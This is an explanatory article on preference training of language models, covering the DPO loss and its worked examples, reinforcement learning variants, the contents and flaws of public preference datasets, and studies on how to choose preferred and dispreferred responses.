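# Preference Training of Language Models: Its Data, Its Effect on Likelihoods, and Whether Gains in Mathematics Carry Over to Other Tasks

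## How preference training works

Preference training is a stage in which a language model learns from comparisons, each recording that one answer to a prompt was judged better than another. It usually comes late, after the developer has trained the model to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate good answers to instructions. The judgement can come from a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

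Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better than the other. Many papers call the preferred response "chosen" or "winner" and the dispreferred response "rejected" or "loser". In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built such pairs from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with written solutions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The preferred response is the first step of the written solution, "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May." A script produced the dispreferred response, "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May", by replacing the digits in that step at random.

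The labels only rank the responses, so a dispreferred response can be correct. For the same step, Lahlou and colleagues also had a weaker model write a dispreferred response, and its sentence is correct (48 clips in April and half as many in May, so 24 in May). Training still penalizes it as the worse answer, just as it penalizes the incorrect 32/4 = 19.

### Log-likelihood and supervised fine-tuning

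A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already in place. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for the model, which the literature often calls a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

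A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Over several hundred tokens such products become too small to handle, so people take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, which is the log-likelihood of the response. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and each further token can only lower it, so long responses tend to have much lower values than short ones. If two log-likelihoods differ by $d$, the probabilities differ by a factor of $e^d$.

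A model can score a response it did not write. Given the text, it computes the probability of each token, so it can train on answers written by people or other models.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the negative log-likelihood, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, on a set of given responses. It teaches only from correct responses, because its loss has no term for incorrect ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for adding a preference stage.

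Preference training also usually starts from a model trained with SFT. The developer keeps a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and measures all later change against it.

### The DPO loss

Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers, trained a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs a labeller would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the fine-tuned model's outputs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss could replace the last two steps. The method, known as DPO, has since become a standard tool. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

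The derivation starts from the goal that the reinforcement learning step already had:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, should earn a high average reward $r$ without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far its probability distribution has moved, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a normalising constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the solution round and write the reward in terms of the model:

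$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues then bring in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Only computable quantities remain:

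$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). Each $\Delta$ is the change in the log-likelihood of one response since preference training began, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. The DPO loss combines the two:

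$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, (\Delta_w - \Delta_l) \big) \right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is the margin, and $\beta$ times the margin is the scaled margin.

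This takes a few lines of code. For each pair of responses, the program needs four log-likelihoods, one for each response under the model being trained and one for each under the reference model.

The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters, has two parts. One raises the log-likelihood of $y_w$ and the other lowers that of $y_l$. Both are multiplied by the same weight, which is close to 1 when the model orders the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

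### A worked example

In this example, $\beta$ is 0.1, and before training the preferred response has a log-likelihood of −40 and the dispreferred response −42. Because the model and the reference are still identical, the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or 0.693, as it is for every pair at the start of training, whatever its log-likelihoods.

After training, the preferred response has a log-probability of −55 and the dispreferred response −95. These are changes of −15 and −53, which give a margin of −15 − (−53) = 38 and a scaled margin of 3.8. The loss is $-\log \sigma(3.8)$, about 0.022. This is a success by the training objective, but the model is now $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) times less likely to produce the preferred response than it was at the start.

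Quite different outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| Outcome | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −55 | −95 | 38 | 0.022 |
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | −30 | −70 | 38 | 0.022 |
| Only the preferred rises | −2 | −42 | 38 | 0.022 |

The DPO loss constrains the difference between two log-likelihoods but not their individual values. An SFT loss on the preferred response would distinguish the outcomes in the table, since its values would be 55, 30 and 2. A falling DPO loss is compatible with every row, including the one where both responses become less likely. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and Lambert describes it as frequent in practice.

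A response can become 3.3 million times less likely without the model being ruined, because small changes at each token multiply over a whole response. If the preferred response has 50 tokens, a fall in its log-probability from −40 to −55 lowers the typical probability per token from about 0.45 to about 0.33. The loss does little to reverse this fall. At a scaled margin of 3.8, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.02, so the pair has nearly stopped influencing the model.

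### Reinforcement learning, and who wrote the answers

DPO works from a fixed file of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) produces its data as it goes. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes answers that beat expectations more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. The expectation comes from one more network, the value model or critic, so that a PPO run has four models to load, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

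$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the size of the group, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* runs, and $A_i$, the advantage, sets how strongly the update favours or discourages answer $i$. If one of four answers is right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. *DeepSeekMath* still took its rewards from a trained reward model. In RL with checkable rewards, a program sets the reward instead, which in mathematics it can do by comparing the final answer with the known one. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO this way in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*.

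On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data are responses from any other source, such as people, other models or a script that alters digits. *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook, notes that on-policy in RL strictly means sampled from the current version of the model, but writers on preference training also apply the term to samples from the checkpoint at which preference training began. PPO and GRPO come close to the strict sense because they keep drawing new samples during training. DPO in its basic form can meet only the looser one. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model and then collecting labels, but they expected most users to use an existing public dataset. If the model that generated that dataset's responses is unavailable, they advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first and using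 the result as the reference model. The *PORT* data are entirely off-policy because they pair human-written solutions with corrupted or borrowed steps.

Samples from the starting checkpoint also become less useful as the model changes during training. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simple method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version sampled all the answers from the initial model, and the other sampled them from the current model as it trained. The two performed about equally early on, when the current model was still close to the initial one, but sampling from the current model did clearly better later. That experiment did not involve DPO, but a fixed set of DPO pairs would become outdated in the same way.

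### Training domain, distance and transfer

The training domain is the kind of task the training prompts come from, and an out-of-domain task is a test task of any other kind. Transfer is a change, either a gain or a loss, that training causes in performance on an out-of-domain task. Showing that training caused the change requires testing the model before and after training, with the same questions and scoring, because a model that does well in both mathematics and coding may already have been good at coding before training.

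*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the gap between domains as a shift in style, topic, or the unstated criteria for a good answer. Going from engineering to cooking questions on Reddit is a small shift because the format stays the same. Going from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles changes the register as well.

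For mathematics it helps to keep three distances apart, and the test sets in *PORT* happen to supply one of each. The training problems came from GSM8K:

- AQuA consists of algebra word problems with multiple-choice answers. It is a new dataset in the same subject.
- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. It is a new subject, still in the form of a question with one right answer.
- LastLetterConcat asks the model to join the last letters of several words. It is a new kind of task, which needs neither arithmetic nor knowledge of a subject.

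Success at one distance is little evidence of success at the next, and researchers set the boundaries differently. *DeepSeekMath* trained with RL on questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a harder set, and called every other benchmark out-of-domain, although those benchmarks were also mathematical. By the scheme above, they count as new datasets at most. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review that classifies generalisation studies, lists cross-domain and cross-task generalisation as separate types. Huan and colleagues sort their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (coding, planning, science and medical questions) and non-reasoning tasks such as conversation and instruction following. Their middle group mixes new subjects with new kinds of task, so its average can hide which of the two changed.

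As Huan and colleagues observe, mathematics is the usual test case because its problems are well posed and its answers, often a single number or expression, are easy to check. The same check can sort sampled answers into preferred and dispreferred, assign rewards in RL and score the final test, all without human labellers. It covers only the final answer, so a wrong argument that reaches the right number passes. Answers to other tasks are harder to check. To score helpfulness, Karouzos and colleagues had to use another language model as judge, and it agreed with human annotators between 62 and 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

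## The public preference datasets and what they contain

Most leading developers do not release their preference pairs, so public knowledge of such data comes from open datasets and from the few developers who release everything they trained on. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the most widely used open datasets. The Allen Institute for AI lists all the preference data used to train two families of open models in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

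The table lists sets that a practitioner is likely to meet, with the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 data in the last three rows. Most descriptions of the other sets come from the survey by Xiao and colleagues and from Djuhera and colleagues. Djuhera and colleagues also used a language model to sort every prompt in their five sets into one of twelve categories. The shares of mathematics and code come from that sorting, and a dash marks sets outside their comparison. The Olmo 3 shares are instead based on the collection each prompt came from, so they leave out any mathematics in the general collections.

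| Dataset | Size | Prompts | Responses | Judge | Mathematics / code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 pairs | Crowdworkers' chats | Language models | Crowdworkers | – |
| SHP (2022) | 385,000 pairs | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit votes | – |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,681 prompts | Mostly ShareGPT | Mostly language models | Over 1,000 annotators | 3.3% / 5.2% |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | About 64,000 prompts, 4 responses each | Six public collections | 17 language models | GPT-4 | 3.6% / 13.4% |
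| Nectar (2023) | 182,954 prompts, 7 responses each | Public collections | Several language models | GPT-4 | – |
| ORPO mix (2024) | 44,218 pairs | Other preference sets | As in those sets | As in those sets, with a minimum score | 28.9% / 8.5% |
| Math-Step-DPO-10K (2024) | 10,795 pairs | Mathematics problems | One language model | Known answers, plus people or GPT-4 | All mathematics |
| Code-Preference-Pairs (2024) | Over 55,000 pairs | Coding problems | Working code and code with planted bugs | None needed | All code |
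| Tülu 3, 8B model (2024) | 271,409 pairs | Mixed | A pool of language models | GPT-4o | 16.7% / 12.4% |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | 200,000 pairs | Mixed | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None (the larger model wins) | 9.7% / 11.7% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 259,922 pairs | Mixed | Qwen3 models and a wider pool | Larger model wins, or GPT-4.1 | 10.4% / 16.0% |

A dataset's own licence may not settle how it can be used, because most of these sets borrow prompts from others. HH-RLHF is a simple case because Anthropic collected it, and AIKosh's *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in an Indian government registry of datasets, gives its licence as MIT, which is permissive. ShareGPT is harder because it consists of ChatGPT conversations that users posted online without agreeing to their use in training. The Tülu 3 developers considered its legal status questionable, so they removed the ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback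 and left out HelpSteer2. Nectar also draws on ShareGPT.

### People as judges

HH-RLHF stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two candidate replies. For the helpfulness part, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the preferred response is the one they did not pick. Refusals will often be preferred in the harmlessness part and rejected in the helpfulness part, and training on the whole set includes both tendencies.

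HH-RLHF and the models that wrote its replies are now four years old, but researchers still use the dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for unreliable labels, uses as training data both the original set and HH-Golden, a version in which better replies replace the preferred ones. If Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) are right in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred response matters most, improving the preferred replies is more useful than improving the rejected ones.

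Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) takes its labels from Reddit votes instead of annotators. Each pair consists of two comments under the same post, which asks a question or gives an instruction in one of 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Because earlier comments have more time to collect votes, SHP treats a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher. The votes don't show whether readers chose the correct answer or the one they enjoyed.

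OpenAI's 2020 dataset of Reddit summary comparisons is narrower still. People chose the better of two short summaries of the same post. These older human-labelled datasets are now also used to test reward models. According to Xiao and colleagues, the RewardBench benchmark includes pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, SHP and the OpenAI summaries. A reward model trained on any of the three has an advantage on that part of the benchmark.

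HelpSteer2 contains ratings rather than choices. Its annotators scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so anyone who wants preference pairs must choose how to combine the five scores. Djuhera and colleagues averaged them. When they then scored the responses with a reward model, the two responses in most pairs received nearly equal scores, so the dataset gives a weak training signal in that form. They also found that 35 per cent of the prompts were of average quality or worse, often because the user had left out context. Its successor, HelpSteer3 (2025), covers more tasks and languages.

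Human judges also disagree, and often they see no difference between two responses. MultiPref, a smaller set from 2024, records each annotator's judgement separately. When *BA-DPO* (2026) prepared it for training, 26 per cent of the rows were ties and had to be removed because DPO cannot use them. A dataset that forces annotators to choose will also contain such cases, but they will be labelled as ordinary preferences and nobody can identify them afterwards.

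### A language model as judge

UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of human annotators. It contains about 64,000 prompts from six collections, including ShareGPT, the instruction collection FLAN, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

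DPO needs pairs, so most people use a binarised form of UltraFeedback with about 63,000 pairs. A common method takes the response with the highest mean score as preferred and picks the dispreferred one at random from those that scored lower. This discards half of the responses and all information about the size of the difference, so mean scores of 4.75 and 4.5 produce the same label as 4.75 and 1.5. Binarising can also produce arbitrary labels at the top of the scale. Djuhera and colleagues report UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses have the same score.

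The choice of judge model seems to make little difference. The Tülu 3 developers had five models, three from OpenAI and two from the Llama 3.1 family, label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a model on each set of labels. The trained models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. All five judges were strong models, so the result may not hold for weak ones, and five similar judges could share the same biases.

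UltraFeedback is still a default choice for research on training methods. The main experiments in *PLC-DPO* use the binarised form, and *BA-DPO* built one of its two corpora from it. Developers of new models instead keep the prompts and replace the responses. *Tulu 3* tested this on the prompts of UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and in each case new responses with new labels gave better results than the originals. A recent recipe that lists UltraFeedback may therefore use only its prompts.

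Nectar ranks seven responses to each prompt, which allows up to 21 pairs per prompt. The ORPO mix, named after another preference loss, is a selection of high-scoring pairs from existing sets. Mathematics makes up 28.9 per cent of it, the largest share among the general sets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, but this is only about 12,800 pairs. The Tülu 3 mix has about 45,000 mathematics pairs, and UltraFeedback has about 2,300.

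Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama model on each set with the same settings. Its score on MATH rose from 12.1 to 22.7 with the Tülu 3 mix, 20.4 with the ORPO mix and 18.8 with UltraFeedback. They suggest that the number of mathematics pairs matters more than their share of the set. The MATH ranking fits this explanation, but on GSM8K the ORPO mix beat the Tülu 3 mix by 82.0 to 79.5, and it also led by a smaller margin with a Qwen model. UltraFeedback also produced well over half of the Tülu 3 mix's gain on MATH with about a twentieth as many mathematics pairs. The sets differ in many other ways, including their total size and the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mathematics pairs.

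### Answer keys and planted errors

When a math problem has a known answer, the simplest way to make preference data is to pair a sampled solution that reaches the answer with one that does not. Every sentence of the rejected solution then counts as dispreferred, including the correct steps.

Math-Step-DPO-10K narrows the comparison to a single step. According to Xiao and colleagues, a model first solves a problem step by step. If the solution goes wrong, a person or GPT-4 finds the faulty step. The model then retries from the correct steps before it until it reaches the known answer. The first step of that successful continuation becomes the preferred response, and the correct steps before the error become part of the prompt.

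For the Natalia problem from GSM8K, the prompt in such a pair would contain the problem and the correct first step, that she sold 24 clips in May. The preferred response would be "48 + 24 = 72 clips in total" and the dispreferred one "48 − 24 = 24 clips in total". The pair can teach the model that this question calls for addition, and it places the correction at the mistaken step, but it can't teach anything about tone, completeness or when to stop. The real pair that Lahlou and colleagues made from the same problem has a similar focus, but a script generated its error, whereas the errors in Math-Step-DPO-10K are a model's own.

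Code-Preference-Pairs also relies on planted errors. The preferred response is working code, and the dispreferred one is the same code with bugs inserted. But the working version also contains explanatory comments, and in some pairs the comments are the only difference. A model can therefore do well on this data by learning to write comments. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model on it, the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, so the model did learn something about code. But its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0 to 45.1. The Qwen model gained about as much on HumanEval and lost nothing on ARC-Challenge.

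Some datasets in technical subjects rank responses by criteria other than correctness. The zsql-postgres-dpo dataset contains around 200,000 pairs of database queries, with the simpler and faster query in each pair marked as preferred. The largest dataset that Xiao and colleagues describe, tasksource_dpo_pairs, has more than 4.8 million training examples, mainly on logical reasoning and on whether one sentence follows from another. It ranks examples written by experts above text from language models.

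### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 trained on

Tülu 3 scaled up the UltraFeedback method. For each prompt, the developers drew four responses from a pool of models, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The mix for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs. About 43 per cent of the pairs reuse prompts from the general fine-tuning mix, 35 per cent test whether the model follows precise instructions, and 15 per cent use UltraFeedback prompts. The remaining 6 per cent use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Supervised fine-tuning had also included those WildChat prompts and some of the instruction-following ones, so the model had already seen more than half of the prompts. The developers list only 19,444 of the pairs, about 7 per cent, as on-policy, meaning that one response comes from Tülu 3's own fine-tuned model. The mix for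 the 70-billion-parameter model is larger, at 334,302 pairs, mainly because it adds 82,783 more WildChat prompts.

Each prompt in Persona IF, one part of the mix, contains a requirement that a program can check, such as that the answer must have exactly three paragraphs. To produce the dispreferred response to the original prompt, GPT-4o loosened the requirement and answered the altered prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for three paragraphs on how to store bread, and the altered one lets the writer choose the length. Both responses could be accurate and well written, but the dispreferred one might have five paragraphs, so the pair would teach the model to follow the length requirement without teaching it anything about storing bread.

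The developers built similar sets for mathematics and code, using problems that GPT-4o had invented for a range of imaginary users. Neither set improved its target scores, and both slightly lowered the average, so the developers left them out of the final mix. The mathematics prompts in that mix come from two public collections, OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath-TIR. GPT-4o judged the responses to these prompts on the same four qualities as all the other responses, with no separate check of the final answer against a key.

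A year later, *Olmo 3* used no judge for much of its preference data. For Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the developers took every preferred response from Qwen3 32B and every dispreferred response from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, on the assumption that the larger model would usually do better. They removed preferred responses that were on unsuitable topics or had traces of another model's identity, but left the dispreferred ones unfiltered. This method takes little compute and works for any prompt. It also means that in a mathematics pair, the preferred answer can be wrong, the dispreferred answer can be correct, or both responses can reach the same final answer.

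The 200,000 prompts for Think include 19,370 from mathematics collections and 23,384 from coding collections. The largest source is WildChat, with 40,701, followed by UltraFeedback, with 32,778. The mathematics prompts include 15,755 of the invented problems that had not helped Tülu 3, now with different responses. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, uses a similar mix of prompts. It adds pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last reply.

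These proportions are a poor guide to what a model will learn. When the developers tried adding coding prompts to the mix for Instruct, scores on coding tests fell. The best dataset size also varied by test, so tuning it on one test can give the wrong size for another. With pairs from the two Qwen models, performance on a chat benchmark and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was still rising at that point.

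### Noise, length and overlap

Djuhera and colleagues estimated label noise by scoring both responses in every pair with a reward model. In the Tülu 3 mix, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 20 to 30 per cent of pairs. Some of these mismatches must be the reward model's own errors. Its training data also included UltraFeedback, so it was hardly an independent check on that set. Still, the disputed labels seem to be worse than the rest. When the researchers removed those pairs from HelpSteer3 and trained again, the average score of a Llama model rose from 51.5 to 52.3 and that of a Qwen model from 58.5 to 58.8. The gains are small given how much data was removed, though the smaller set also takes less compute to train on.

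Researchers who study noise often add it on purpose. *PLC-DPO* swaps the two responses in up to 30 per cent of pairs, chosen at random. That rate is realistic by the estimate above, but choosing the pairs at random may not be, since real mistakes are probably most common where the two responses are close in quality.

Bias towards length is a more systematic fault. AI judges tend to prefer longer responses, and larger models tend to write them, so both ways of making pairs favour length. Before filtering, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the other in a fifth of the GPT-judged Olmo 3 pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs from the two Qwen models. Models trained on such data become wordier, so Olmo 3 capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of the Instruct data. This lowered scores on mathematics tests at first, because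 long answers help there, but the less wordy model did better after the reinforcement learning that followed. Tülu 3 adjusted for length in the loss instead, dividing each response's change in log-likelihood by its number of tokens.

Duplicated prompts are easy to overlook when the copies are in different datasets. UltraFeedback prompts appear in Nectar, in the Tülu 3 mix (41,635 of them) and in both Olmo 3 mixes. Someone who combines UltraFeedback with the Tülu 3 mix for variety will train on many of the same prompts twice. The responses differ, but different responses to the same prompt seem to add little. *Tulu 3* tested this by forming more pairs from the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, which expanded the set from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Average performance hardly changed, and scores on GSM8K and two other tests fell slightly. Adding new prompts did improve results.

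The most serious fault for measuring progress is overlap with test sets. The Tülu 3 developers compared training prompts with test questions and counted a question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in runs of eight that also occurred in a single prompt. This method catches copies and problems in which only the numbers differ, but misses thorough paraphrases. They had to remove 11.3 per cent of NuminaMath-TIR to eliminate its overlap with MATH. They also removed TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback. A model trained on the original UltraFeedback has already seen some of the questions when it is tested on TruthfulQA.

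Leaked test questions don't inflate every score. The Olmo 3 developers compared clean and contaminated data at an earlier stage, before any preference training. Removing the overlap lowered some results substantially, including those on one version of MATH. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after the clean-up, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. Since the effect can go either way, nobody can correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard amount, and it is safer to remove the overlap before training.

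## Selecting pairs: answer quality, contrast and who wrote the answers

Even with the prompts fixed, whoever builds a preference dataset must decide how good the preferred response should be, how much worse the dispreferred one should be, and whether the model being trained or another author should write them. Several of the main studies start from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the fine-tuned checkpoint on which the Tülu 3 developers began their own preference training. This makes the evidence easier to compare than usual, but much of the advice below therefore rests on one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

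### How good the preferred response should be

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one series of runs, the dispreferred response was always the worst one, and the preferred response varied from low to best. In the other, the preferred response was always the best one, and the dispreferred response varied. The table gives the results on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length.

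| Preferred | Dispreferred | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before preference training) | | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the preferred response added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the dispreferred response moved the score by only 2.9 points, although its average reward score varied over a wider range. The pattern was the same but weaker on a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2.

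In the first series, however, a better preferred response also widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so either change could explain the gain. Pan and colleagues therefore built further sets to separate the two effects. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, better preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. With the preferred responses held fixed, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the score only from 31.6 to 33.0. This is good evidence that the quality of the preferred response matters more for chat. The evidence for mathematics is much weaker. GSM8K scores changed by 0.7 and −0.1 points in the same two comparisons, and all seven trained models in the table score within about two points of one another.

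The study also derives the model that would minimize the DPO loss exactly:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred responses and $\pi_l$ is the distribution of dispreferred responses. The derivation assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. A response gains probability if it is more common among the preferred responses than among the dispreferred ones. If the dispreferred responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model would reproduce the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve.

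### When DPO reduces to supervised fine-tuning

Their second argument concerns a form of online DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new dispreferred ones. Near the start of training, every pair has a weight of about one half in the gradient. The gradient also pushes down the dispreferred responses, but these are samples from the current model, and over such samples the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero. (The probabilities must sum to one, so the model cannot make everything it writes less likely.) The downward push therefore cancels, and for small $\beta$ this remains:

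$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \left( \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \right)$$

This is SFT on the preferred responses plus a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiment that tested it, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 on GSM8K, while continued SFT on the same UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8 and 79.5.

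The derivation supports treating online DPO as SFT only when margins are small and the preferred responses stay fixed during training. Margins must be small because the derivation replaces the logistic function with a straight line. At a scaled margin of 3.8, the value in the earlier worked example, the true weight is 0.02, but the straight line gives −0.45. The second condition is a more important limit because many online methods sample both responses from the current model and then label them, so the preferred responses also change during training.

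### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed that a model can learn from answers worse than its own, so the quality of the preferred response does not set a ceiling. They proposed that the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when SFT on the preferred response would make it worse.

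In their simplest experiment, the researchers counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned to write more headings, and the pairs included no examples of too many. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings hardly changed it.

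They then rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data without a strong model or a judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every dispreferred one. Training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original pairs raised it to 63.0, and GPT-4o's judgements alone had cost about $10,000. The Olmo 3 pairs follow the same method but use models much further apart in size, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.

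A small model can be better at mathematics than a larger one. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the 31.2 of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the rise to 42.6 on that test is not an example of learning from weaker answers. On GSM8K, however, Tülu-3-8B-SFT did improve after training on pairs from models that score lower than it does. Its score rose from 76.0 to 79.8 with pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B, which score 66.2 and 39.2, and to 81.5 with pairs from Llama 3.2 3B (75.7) and 1B (44.4).

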